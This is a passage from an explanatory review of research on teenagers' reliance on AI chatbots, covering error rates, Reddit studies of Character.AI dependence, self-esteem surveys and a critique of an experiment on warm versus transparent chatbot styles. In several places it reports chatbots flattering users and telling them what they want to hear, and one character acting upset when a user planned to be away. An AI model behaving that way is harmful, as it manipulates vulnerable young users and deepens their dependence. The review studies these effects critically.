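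A warning can also describe where a system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, distinguishes warnings attached to a particular answer from descriptions of how accurate the AI is in a given situation. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin that tested the second kind, in which a short text explaining that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. For a teenager, the equivalent might be a note that the chatbot is good at algebra but often wrong about local bus times. She would then know which answers to check, which she can't learn from a general warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes."

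Signs of doubt may also be valuable because AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit when they are unsure. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), also not specifically about teenagers, participants could answer a question or say they didn't know. With access to AI advice, they almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on their accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer right and felt about two and a half times as confident. Some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without the advice.

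Rewarding participants for accuracy led them to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. The experiments didn't test advice that sounded unsure, so they don't show whether a chatbot that expressed doubt would make it easier for a pupil to leave a question blank.

### When "it is usually right" is good enough

Whether accepting an answer unchecked is sensible depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the Estonian experiment it was wrong half the time, by design, so the students' imperfect judgement was better than accepting everything. With a more accurate chatbot, the same judgement would do harm. If students went on accepting 72 percent of right answers and 52 percent of wrong ones, their sound decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) would be as follows:

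| Right answers out of 100 | Sound decisions if they accept everything | Sound decisions if they judge as the Estonian students did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 67 |
| 95 | 95 | 70 |
| 99 | 99 | 71 |

For students with this level of judgement, accepting every answer works as well as going by what looks wrong to them when the chatbot is right about 63 percent of the time. Above that, accepting every answer works better. Students would probably reject fewer answers from a better chatbot, so the table doesn't predict how they would actually do. But it shows why general suspicion does more harm as chatbots improve.

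Chatbots have improved a great deal since these experiments. The French pupils used ChatGPT 3.5 and other models that are now old, and the Estonian puzzles, written for grades 7 and 8, come from an October 2024 test of GPT-4o. A leading chatbot in late 2026 should get nearly all such puzzles right. For ordinary school maths, a pupil can now reasonably believe that a chatbot is usually right and accept its answer on that basis, though she may learn less than if she had done the exercise herself.

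Looking an answer up is more reliable than judging it by eye, but it takes time. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches any error. If a chatbot is wrong one time in five, a pupil finds an error every 10 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in 100, she finds one every 200 minutes. Few people would do that much checking for a worksheet, but many would for a question about how much medicine to take or whether a sauce contains gluten, because a single mistake could be far worse than losing three hours.

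The belief that a chatbot is "usually right" can also be true on average but misleading about a particular question. Suppose a girl asks 90 questions about common school topics, where the chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time, and 10 about obscure ones, where it is wrong 30 percent of the time. She can expect about four errors in 100 answers, so the chatbot is right about 96 percent of the time. But about three of those errors will be in the answers to the obscure questions, so she would find most of the errors by checking only those 10 answers.

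Lee and colleagues point out that language models are less accurate on subjects that rarely appear in their training data. One of the Shanghai interviewees often received distorted or invented answers about lesser-known topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy. In the American workshops, Sam, 16, thought ChatGPT would have been "really really helpful" when his grandfather had a rare neurological disorder that the family knew little about. A family might therefore find a chatbot most appealing for the kind of subject it is least reliable on.

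Longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. If each factual claim has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a reply with 20 claims has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. A pupil who has learned from single maths answers that the chatbot is nearly always right may expect a two-page history summary to be just as reliable.

Teenagers can't easily work out these error rates for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments, not specifically about teenagers, in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI system's advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a system that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True advice was more convincing than false advice only when people could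 discuss it with the system and already felt confident of the right answer.

Schoolwork sometimes shows teenagers that a chatbot was wrong. A pupil who copies a wrong answer into a maths exercise can see the mistake when the marked work comes back. But a teacher may not notice a date the chatbot invented in an essay, and teachers don't mark the advice it gives about a fight with a friend.

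## Teenagers who become dependent on chatbots

On Reddit, some teenagers write that they have lost sleep, skipped classes and stopped answering friends because of Character.AI. This may be because they have come to see the chatbot as a person, or they may know that it isn't one and return to it anyway for comfort or company they lack elsewhere.

### What 318 Reddit posts describe

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, collected posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI with more than 2.5 million members. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company restricted open-ended chat for under-18s. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "rely", and later added others, including "quit", "unhealthy" and "craving". After they removed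 duplicates and posts that had been deleted, 5,535 remained.

Most Reddit accounts don't show the user's age, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, look in each post for strong evidence that the writer was 13 to 17. One researcher also classified 100 of the posts by hand. The model and the researcher agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.74 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model picked out 497 posts, and the researchers kept 318 after checking them. These came from 291 accounts, so a few prolific writers didn't dominate. Nobody verified the ages, so the sample could include adults posing as teenagers.

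One researcher then coded the posts using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioral addiction, which others have applied to gaming and social media.

| Component | Meaning | Most common sign in the posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The activity clashes with the rest of life or with the person's own wishes | Frustration at their own use | 60 |
| Salience | It dominates thoughts and routines | Attachment to the bots | 43 |
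| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Anger or sadness about changes to the site | 22 |
| Relapse | The person quits and returns | Going back after a break | 15 |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Use that began casually and grew | 13 |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to feel better | Improved mood | 13 |

Some posts fit these descriptions closely. One teenager had repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Another had spent 89 hours on screen in a week, almost 13 hours a day.

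Other posts fit the addiction model less well. Most of those coded as withdrawal were complaints about updates, and only five described thinking about the bots after quitting. A boy who is annoyed that the filters have become stricter may be distressed at losing a companion, or he may just dislike the new version. Similarly, a hobby that grows from weekly to daily is evidence of tolerance only if the person needs more of it to get the same satisfaction. The researchers were looking for Griffiths's six components from the start, so finding all six doesn't show that addiction is the best description. They acknowledge that the model may have oversimplified what the teenagers were feeling.

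### Why the posts can't show how common dependence is

The search selected people who had a problem and had noticed it, since a teenager who chats with a bot for ten minutes a week has little reason to write a post containing the word "addicted". That probably also explains why conflict was the most common component, because people use the words "quit" and "unhealthy" when they are unhappy with their own behavior.

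The study can't estimate how common dependence is because it has no total to divide the 318 posts by. The posts could have come from a forum where dependence is rare or from one where it is common but few people write about it. Dependent teenagers who are content, or too ashamed to post, wouldn't appear in the sample.

Percentages within the 318 posts are also hard to interpret, because Namvarpour and colleagues had no comparison group of teenagers who use Character.AI without any trouble. For example, they coded 22 posts, or 7 percent, as treating the chatbot as a companion or real person. If the figure were also 7 percent in a comparison group, treating a bot this way would have no connection with dependence, whereas if it were 1 percent, the connection would be strong.

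The same caution applies to the teenagers' reasons for starting. The researchers assigned 76 codes for emotional reasons (coping, loneliness and mental health support) and 18 for creativity or boredom, and they take this as a sign that emotional motives are more typical of teenagers who become overreliant. But "escaping" was one of the search terms, which may have favored posts about emotional motives. Teenagers asking strangers for help may also mention their depression and leave out that they first opened the app out of boredom.

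Surveys are better for estimating how common such reliance is. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites research by the Rithm Project in which 18 percent of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Among those who used chatbots for emotional support, nearly half did so more often than they turned to people. This is an imperfect sign of dependence, because it would include a boy who never discusses his feelings with anyone and asks ChatGPT for comfort only twice a year.

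### Do they think the chatbot is a person?

Only 22 posts in total got the code for treating the chatbot as a companion or real person, so at least 21 of the 43 posts about attachment did not get it. This is evidence against the idea that dependence comes from mistaking the chatbot for a person, but it is weak because a teenager asking how to quit may not mention what they think the chatbot is.

The code is also ambiguous. It covers romantic and "deeply personal bonds" that blur fiction and reality, so a boy who calls a character his girlfriend while knowing she is software could get the same code as one who believes she loves him.

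The content of the posts is more informative than the count. One teenager felt anxious away from the bot, but felt bad while chatting with it because they saw bots as fake. Another had stopped drawing and writing, and regretted giving all those ideas to a bot they felt had no soul. A third had sought out characters to act as romantic partners, parents and best friends, and felt even more isolated because they were only AI. The researchers reworded every quotation to protect the writers, so these details are reliable but the exact wording is not.

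These teenagers knew what they were talking to and still struggled to stop. Even a few clear cases show that a person can become dependent without a mistaken belief about the chatbot, regardless of how the researchers chose the posts. But these cases don't show how often this happens or whether a mistaken belief makes dependence more likely.

Other posts suggest that some teenagers do attribute feelings to a chatbot character. One teenager was afraid to sleep before an update in case their "lover" was gone by morning, and wrote that both they and the character were terrified. Another acknowledged that people say AI has no soul, but asked what it really means to live.

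A larger study from September 2026 found the same mixture. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers. They again used a language model to identify teenagers, based on direct statements of age and indirect clues such as references to parents and exams. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of those the model labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

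The larger collection still has a selection problem. The researchers gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and told the model to look especially for passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. They make no claim about how common these experiences are. The collection may also include some posts from the earlier study.

One user in the new study felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real" (the researchers' paraphrase). Another described a character that responded as if upset whenever the user planned to be away. Someone who reads such a reply may feel guilty before thinking about whether anyone is hurt, much as people cry over a novel. Changing the replies might help more than reminding the first user that the chatbot has no feelings, which that user already knows.

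Another user sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. This confusion, like mistaking a dream for a real event, doesn't require believing that the chatbot is a person. It suggests that teenagers may know a conversation is artificial and still not keep it separate from the rest of their lives.

Namvarpour and colleagues propose that a chatbot seems to take part in a relationship when its replies fit what the user has just written, it appears to remember their shared past, and it has a recognizable personality. This would explain why one user described a character as dead after an update changed its manner. The researchers based the proposal on reading users' posts and haven't tested it. If they are right, believing that the chatbot knows them may matter more to users than believing it is human. A lesson on how chatbots predict words doesn't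 directly address the belief that the chatbot knows the user, especially when it really does store details about them.

### When not being a person is the attraction

Hopelab, an American nonprofit, and the Center for Digital Thriving spoke to 30 people aged 14 to 22 in the spring of 2026. Nineteen were high-school students in focus groups, some of whom didn't use AI for emotional support. The other 11 did, and were interviewed individually. The organizers deliberately included many young people of color and LGBTQ+ young people. Most of those quoted are young adults rather than teenagers.

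Some young people confide in chatbots partly because they don't see them as people. One teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged: "It's just me and a chatbot." A young adult woman said she could tell AI anything because it isn't a person who could use her business against her. Marika, the Polish girl, also preferred to confide in something that isn't alive.

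A young adult man preferred ChatGPT to therapy because it answered "as if" it had been through the same things as him. He added that "it knows what you want to hear." He seems to recognize the imitation and value it anyway. A teenage girl was more worried about chatbots telling people what they want to hear. She asked why anyone with a listener that always agrees would "go talk to somebody who might disagree with you?" She understands sycophancy well, but even someone who understands it could be drawn to a chatbot that always agrees.

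Hopelab lists other reasons that have little to do with what a chatbot is. Participants didn't want to burden friends, needed someone at four in the morning, or wanted more detailed advice than their parents gave. After his team lost its best player to injury, one teenage boy asked a chatbot how to stay calm before a soccer game, since his father had only told him to focus.

These interviews can show why people think they use chatbots, but not which reasons lead to dependence. Most of the examples describe ordinary use of a convenient service. In the example closest to harm, a young adult became irritated when friends didn't reply as quickly as the chatbot did.

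### The case for unmet needs

The largest body of evidence about which teenagers turn to AI for company comes from a Czech school survey. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) sorts 42,772 pupils aged 13 to 17 into groups with high, moderate and low self-esteem, based on questions about home, school and peers.

| | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem | Odds ratio |
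|---|---|---|---|
| Has talked to AI as a friend | 25% | 43% | 2.24 |
| Thinks AI could replace friends | 11% | 23% | 2.44 |
| Feels AI understands them better than other people do | 8% | 21% | 3.20 |
| Finds it easier to confide in AI than in a person | 7% | 20% | 3.31 |
| Says AI helps when they feel lonely or sad | 6% | 17% | 3.08 |

An odds ratio compares two groups by how many people in each say yes for every one who says no. Most pupils hadn't talked to AI as a friend, but 43% of those with low self-esteem had, compared with 25% of those with high self-esteem. The odds are therefore a little over twice as high in the low self-esteem group (43 to 57, against 25 to 75), although the percentage who said yes is less than twice as high.

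Pupils with low self-esteem were more likely both to use AI for company and to feel that it understood them. This can create a link between the belief and the use even if neither affects the other. The percentages allow a rough estimate of its strength. Among 100 pupils with low self-esteem and 100 with high self-esteem, 29 would feel better understood by AI than by people. If that feeling made no difference to how likely pupils within each group were to talk to AI as a friend, 11 of the 29 (38 percent) would do so, compared with 57 of the other 171 (33 percent).

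In Common Sense Media's survey, the corresponding gap was much larger. About 80 percent of young people who felt better understood by AI had discussed their feelings with it, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The questions and countries differ, but self-esteem alone is unlikely to explain most of that gap. Loneliness, the belief that AI understands them better, or the experience of confiding in it might explain more. The Czech groups also reflect self-esteem only roughly, because many pupils fell near the boundaries between them.

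The Czech researchers asked about uses and beliefs, not loss of control or harm, so they didn't measure dependence. They also surveyed each pupil only once, so they can't show whether low self-esteem came before AI use. Pupils answered at school under a teacher's supervision, which may have discouraged some from admitting to private conversations.

The same paper cites a study of adolescents by Herbener and Damholdt that fits the unmet-needs account particularly well. Those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and felt less supported by other people than those who used them for practical tasks or not at all. Yet they saw the chatbot as a tool for managing their emotions and rarely described it as a friend.

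### Which came first?

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, at an average age of 13, and found that distress predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later distress. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers date both surveys to 2022 and their definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri. The definition printed in the paper also names ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and its Chinese rival ERNIE Bot, released in 2023, so either the survey dates or the printed wording must be inexact.

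The effects were modest. Among pupils who started with the same level of AI dependence, those whose depression score was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher on dependence later. That is less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. For anxiety, the figure was 0.08. The effects of dependence on later depression and anxiety were both about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

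Huang and colleagues also asked the pupils why they used AI. Depressed and anxious pupils later reported using it more to escape from problems and to avoid being alone, and pupils with these motives later became more dependent. Using AI for entertainment or information didn't predict dependence. These findings support the unmet-needs account, although the first two motives explained only a small part of the effect of distress on dependence.

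The study estimated that the share of pupils who were dependent rose from 17 to 24 percent between the two rounds. These figures deserve less weight because the researchers counted anyone whose average answer to five statements was above 2, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). If 2 meant "disagree", a pupil who disagreed with four of the statements and agreed with one would have counted as dependent.

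Distress is a more plausible cause because it came first, but the order doesn't prove that it is one. A girl who was bullied all year might become depressed in spring and turn to AI in autumn, both because of the bullying. Huang and colleagues allowed for age, gender and family status, but they couldn't allow for everything that might cause both distress and dependence.

### How a need might turn into dependence

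Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, give the most detailed description of how teenagers become dependent on chatbots. Between June and October 2025, they interviewed 38 Chinese secondary-school pupils. Teachers nominated pupils who seemed dependent on AI, and these pupils answered six yes-or-no questions, such as whether they felt restless after a day without it. Those who answered yes to at least four could take part.

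The researchers describe a cycle in which a pupil turns to AI because something is missing and keeps using it because it works well enough. Over time, the pupil gets less practice at solving problems and dealing with people, so both become harder and the pupil needs AI even more.

Teenagers who become dependent on chatbots may be missing something other than affection. A boy in grade 11 was bad at physics and feared his teacher would call him stupid if he asked for help. He needed explanations, so his case is closer to relying on a chatbot for answers. A girl in grade 9 told AI her secrets because her parents might lecture her for overthinking. She called it a safe "tree hole", a Chinese expression for a place to whisper what you can't tell anyone.

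The last step in the cycle has the weakest support. One boy said that a chatbot quickly soothed him, while a quarrel with a friend could depress him for days. He may have lost practice at handling quarrels or may always have taken them hard. Huang and colleagues did not find that dependence made distress worse. However, they measured anxiety and depression rather than social skills, and the technology was much less capable than it is now.

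All 38 pupils showed signs of dependence, so the interviews can't show that unmet needs distinguish them from other pupils. Many of their classmates are probably also afraid to ask a physics teacher a question, and many of those classmates may use AI without trouble. Gong and Li would have needed to interview some of them for comparison.

In 18 of the 318 Reddit posts, teenagers used Character.AI less after they made friends, began a relationship or became busy with other things. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. The unmet-needs account predicts this, though cutting down may also have given some of them more time to meet people. In another 17 posts, teenagers left or lost interest because stricter filters had made the conversations dull. Their lives hadn't necessarily improved, so how much teenagers use a chatbot must also depend on the product itself.

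Both explanations can be partly right. Gong and Li list humanlike conversation as one of a chatbot's attractions, and a girl in grade 9 told them the chatbot felt like "an ideal friend tailored just for me". Loneliness may lead a teenager to look for company, and the chatbot's humanlike conversation makes it seem like company. This fits an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which the adolescents who preferred a warmer chatbot tended to have poorer relationships.

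### Studies that measure the belief

Few studies have directly asked teenagers how humanlike a chatbot seems and compared their answers with their reliance on it. *Determinants of rural middle school students' adoption of AI chatbots* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It surveyed 317 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in rural China, who watched a video about a mental health chatbot and said whether they intended to use it. *Addicted to AI?* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) measured dependence itself, but in adults, surveying 565 university students training to be teachers.

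| | Li and colleagues | Jiang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Pupils in grades 7–12 | Adult students |
| What they were asked about AI | Whether it seems human and feels warm | Whether they feel attached to it as a social partner |
| What the researchers compared this with | Intention to use a mental health chatbot | Dependence on AI for study tasks |
| Correlation | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Effect after allowing for other factors | 0.18 | 0.28 |

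Both correlations are moderate, and each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the outcome. The bottom row shows how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the belief or attachment rises by one standard deviation and the other measured factors stay the same.

For the rural pupils, the true figure may lie between the two. Pupils who found the chatbot humanlike also tended to expect it to improve their mental health (a correlation of 0.61). If they expected it to help because it seemed human, adjusting for that expectation hides part of the effect of believing it is humanlike. But some pupils may have given high marks to everything because they liked the video, which would inflate the correlation.

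One of the three statements about humanlikeness was that the chatbot can socialize like a human "and has its own consciousness". The average answer was 3.6 out of 5, which leans towards agreement. Pupils couldn't agree with only the first half, so the score doesn't show that most of them thought the chatbot was conscious. The pupils also hadn't used the chatbot. Being willing to try a mental health chatbot is very different from depending on one, and trying one may be sensible for a pupil whose school has no counselor.

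Jiang and Wang's students had used AI, and 54% said their first reaction to a task was to ask it. Dependence here meant relying on AI for answers, which included using it for work they could do themselves, struggling without it and failing to check what it produced. Impulsivity predicted this dependence more strongly than attachment did (0.40 compared with 0.28). Trust in AI's accuracy had no reliable effect once the researchers allowed for the other factors. A student can apparently feel attached to a chatbot and also rely on it for coursework, but the survey can't show whether the attachment encouraged the reliance or grew out of long hours of use.

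Research on emotional dependence has similar findings, again mostly among adults. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them with college or university students. People who were more emotionally dependent on AI tended to see it as more humanlike and warm. They also tended to be lonelier and to have more anxious attachment, a lasting worry that other people will leave or don't care enough. These factors probably overlap, since Epley and colleagues' account predicts that lonely people will see more of a mind in a machine. The link between seeing AI as humanlike and depending on it could therefore partly reflect loneliness.

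Most of the studies in the review surveyed people only once. Huang and colleagues followed the largest sample, which was Chinese, over time, but they asked about motives for using AI rather than beliefs about it. Li and colleagues, and Jiang and Wang, asked how humanlike AI seemed or how attached people felt to it, but only once. None of the three studies can show whether teenagers who see more of a mind in a chatbot later depend on it more.

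## An experiment with two ways for a chatbot to describe itself

In December 2025, Kim, Xie and Yang published an experiment on how a chatbot's way of talking affects adolescents' impressions of it. The participants were 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data.

Each adolescent read two imaginary conversations in random order. In both, a student is upset because classmates ignored the student's ideas in a group project. One chatbot replies in a relational style, with warm first-person language that implies care and commitment. The other replies in a transparent style, with supportive but informational language and a statement that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated each chatbot after reading its conversation, then said which one they would rather use. Parents also read both conversations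 and chose a chatbot for their child.

### How the conversations differ

The researchers had ChatGPT draft both conversations. They asked for one AI that acts like a best friend and another that is caring but open about having no real emotions.

| | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" | "That sounds challenging." |
| Its own feelings | "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you" | "AI doesn't experience feelings" |
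| Response to the student's plan | "That's super brave of you!" | "That seems like a thoughtful decision." |
| Promise | "I've got your back no matter what happens." | None |
| Explanation of what went wrong | None | "Sometimes groups overlook valuable ideas unintentionally." |
| Number of replies | 5 | 6 |

The transparent chatbot makes its statement about feelings only once, in its first reply. ChatGPT's draft repeated the statement near the end, but the version that families read did not. In the first reply, the sentence with this statement also says that AI "knows" being ignored can be upsetting, so even this chatbot sounds a little like someone who understands.

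Kim and colleagues meant the two conversations to be equally helpful, and both chatbots encourage the student to speak up. But the transparent one gives more reasons, suggesting that the group may have overlooked the ideas by accident and that an explanation could make everyone more open. The students also differ. One has had an "awful" day and thanks the chatbot, while the other has had a day that "wasn't good" and worries about being annoying. Some readers may have preferred the relational chatbot partly because its student seemed to feel better.

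### What adolescents and parents preferred

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. They appear to cover 253 of the adolescents and 264 of the parents, judging by the published statistics. Of all 284 adolescents, about 60 percent chose the relational chatbot and 12 percent chose the transparent one.

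The wording of the questions may have made parents and children look more different than they are. The adolescents chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". The parents' answer options also described one as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the other as the honest "helper" chatbot, and few parents would object to an honest chatbot. Parents were also choosing for someone else. A 15-year-old who likes the relational chatbot might still pick the transparent one for a younger brother.

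Even with those labels, more than half of the parents chose the best-friend chatbot, especially when they imagined a child who was lonely or felt judged by other children. Several adolescents liked that the transparent chatbot was honest about what it was.

### How the adolescents rated the chatbots

The adolescents rated both chatbots on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
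|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The relational chatbot scored higher on everything. Kim and colleagues found every gap statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

The human-likeness score is an average of five ratings. One runs from "machine-like" to "human-like", but another runs from "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", which has little to do with being human. None measures whether adolescents think the chatbot has feelings or cares about them. The instructions also told them that both conversations were with an AI. A girl could therefore give the relational chatbot a 5 because it talks like her friends do, and still be as sure as Roxy, the 13-year-old in the German interviews, that it feels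 nothing. The experiment shows that style affects how human a chatbot seems, but it can't show whether style affects what teenagers believe a chatbot is.

Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five scales, but boys' and girls' ratings of the transparent one did not clearly differ. Older adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly less than younger ones did. Age made no clear difference to how human it seemed.

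### Were the two chatbots equally helpful?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found both styles similarly helpful. They infer that relational language mainly changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot, not how useful they think it is. If so, designers could make chatbots more transparent without making them seem less useful.

But the researchers treat the gap for trust as real, and the gap for helpfulness is larger. The adolescents may have disagreed more about helpfulness. Statistical significance depends on both the average gap and how consistently people rate one chatbot higher.

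The paper's supplementary results suggest a different explanation. The main analysis adjusted for some combination of the covariates age, gender and parents' education, and the researchers later repeated it with other covariates, one at a time. The table gives the F statistic, which is larger when a gap is larger relative to chance variation. Here, values above about 3.9 are statistically significant.

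| What the analysis allowed for | F for trust | F for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or parents' education (main analysis) | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Use of companion apps | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Any mental health diagnosis | 20.5 | 31.8 |
| Depression diagnosis | 10.5 | 19.2 |
| Anxiety diagnosis | 13.3 | 16.4 |

In all four later analyses shown here, the helpfulness gap was significant and clearer than the trust gap. Neither gap was significant when the researchers controlled for how often adolescents used ChatGPT, whether they had used any AI chatbot, or whether they had an autism diagnosis.

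It is odd that covariates matter so much, because every adolescent rated both chatbots. An adolescent's age is the same for both ratings, so it can't explain why he rates one chatbot lower than the other. Age could matter if the gap between the two ratings differed between older and younger children. But in the later analyses, the gap clearly depended on a covariate in only one case, which concerned likability.

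The most likely cause is how common software handles covariates. Unless researchers first subtract the average from each covariate, the software tests the gap for someone who scores zero on all of them, including an age of zero if age is a covariate.

Suppose the average gap among 11- to 15-year-olds is 0.40, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.07. The gap is almost six times its standard error, which is very strong evidence that it isn't due to chance. If the software extends the line back to age zero, 13 years below the average age, the standard error grows to about 0.65, and the same gap of 0.40 is no longer statistically significant.

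This would explain the rest of the pattern too. For human-likeness, F was only 5.1 in the main analysis but 102.5 when the researchers allowed for companion app use instead. Zero on that question presumably meant "has never used one", which was true of about four in ten of the adolescents, so the software would have had plenty of data there. Only 6 percent had never used a general-purpose chatbot, which could be why allowing for any AI use made the results so much weaker.

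So the adolescents probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful. Even without the technical problem, a non-significant difference wouldn't show that the two chatbots were equally helpful. The transparent chatbot still did well, averaging 3.88 out of 5. "Helpful" can also include comforting, which may be most of what a student wants after a bad day at school.

### Who preferred the relational style

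The researchers also asked about the adolescents' relationships and mood. The scores below use standard scales on which a reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

| | Who answered | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | Parent | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | Adolescent | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | Adolescent | 51.3 | 44.9 |

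All three differences were significant. Parents also reported poorer peer relationships for the relational group than for adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms didn't clearly differ.

The groups differed in anxiety because adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, while those who preferred the relational one were about as anxious as average. The transparent group had at most 35 adolescents, so a few very calm ones could have noticeably lowered its average anxiety.

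The two groups' anxiety levels overlap a great deal. If someone picked one adolescent at random from each group, the one who preferred the relational chatbot would be more anxious about two times in three, compared with one in two if anxiety were unrelated to preference. Most of the adolescents preferred the relational style, so a parent can't infer much about a child from that preference.

For social isolation, the paper reports a p-value of 0.050 (F = 3.04) in the text, right at the usual threshold for significance, but 0.029 (F = 3.58) in a figure caption. Both can't be right for the same analysis, but the difference matters little because no two groups differed clearly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. According to the main text, the isolation result also held up whichever covariate they added, but it is described as marginal in the supplement after allowing for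 companion apps.

These results fit the idea that unmet needs draw teenagers to chatbots, but they measure a preference between two conversations, and a stressed boy may simply like a kind reply better than one that cites research. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of evidence on young people's wellbeing, cites the results as suggesting "an elevated risk of emotional reliance". Kim and colleagues raise the same possibility but acknowledge that their data don't directly show reliance.

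### What a transcript can't show

The adolescents in the study read a student's conversation with a chatbot instead of talking to one themselves, then rated how emotionally close the chatbot felt "to me." They had to imagine being that student, and some were probably better at it than others. In a real chat, a teenager brings up her own problem, and the chatbot may misunderstand it or keep repeating the same reassurance.

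Reading the two conversations together may also have made each style stand out more. "That sounds challenging" seems colder right after "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" A teenager who uses only one chatbot doesn't have that comparison. The researchers could reduce this effect by comparing only the ratings of the conversation each adolescent read first, though they would lose some precision.

The experiment measured trust with a single rating from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", without specifying what the trust was for. One adolescent might have been thinking about whether the chatbot would keep a secret, and another about whether its advice was good.

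The families came from an online research platform, where parents signed up and passed a link to their child. The researchers couldn't be sure that the child answered rather than the parent. Ninety percent of the adolescents had used ChatGPT and 58 percent had used a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika, so the results may not apply to children using a chatbot for the first time.

### Warmth and the statement about feelings

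The experiment is a limited guide to whether chatbots should say they have no feelings, mainly because the conversations also differed in many other ways. The transparent chatbot was less warm, gave less praise and made no promises. Adolescents may have felt less close to it because it said it had no feelings, or because it sounded impersonal.

Two extreme possibilities would produce the same result for closeness. The table shows the ratings four chatbots would receive under each possibility, but the experiment included only the chatbots in the first and last rows.

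| Chatbot | If only warmth matters | If only the statement matters |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, no statement (like the relational one) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Warm, with the statement | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Cool, no statement | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Cool, with the statement (like the transparent one) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Kim and colleagues recommend that chatbots for young people state AI's emotional limits and repeat these statements over time. They think this could make chatbots seem less human without making them cold. But they didn't test a warm chatbot that makes such a statement (second row of the table). If only warmth matters, adding the statement would have no effect.

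They recognize that warmth may have contributed to their results and that tone is hard to separate from the rest of a chatbot's style. Their data give some reason to worry about this. Adolescents' ratings of the relational chatbot's likability and helpfulness had a very high correlation of 0.80. Many may have formed one general impression, such as "this one is nice", and then marked every scale to match.

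*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) provides independent evidence that warmth matters. In this experiment, which was not specifically about teenagers, researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. People felt closer to the warmer versions at every level of competence. Closeness increased by 0.76 points from the least to the most warmth, compared with 0.41 points from the least to the most competence.

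### Studies that come closer

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) separated chatbot behaviors more carefully. A language model wrote 2,240 conversations, playing both the user and the chatbot. In each conversation, the chatbot showed either none or one of 15 behaviors, such as expressing emotion, claiming a personal bond, or giving a disclaimer like "As an AI chatbot". The users' opening messages were the same for every behavior, which avoids the problem of one student having an "awful" day and the other a day that "wasn't good".

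More than 4,000 adults in two studies rated these conversations. Overall, the 13 companion-like behaviors made people like and trust chatbots less, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Women and older people reacted more negatively than others, which does fit with boys being keener on the relational chatbot than girls, and adolescents keener than parents.

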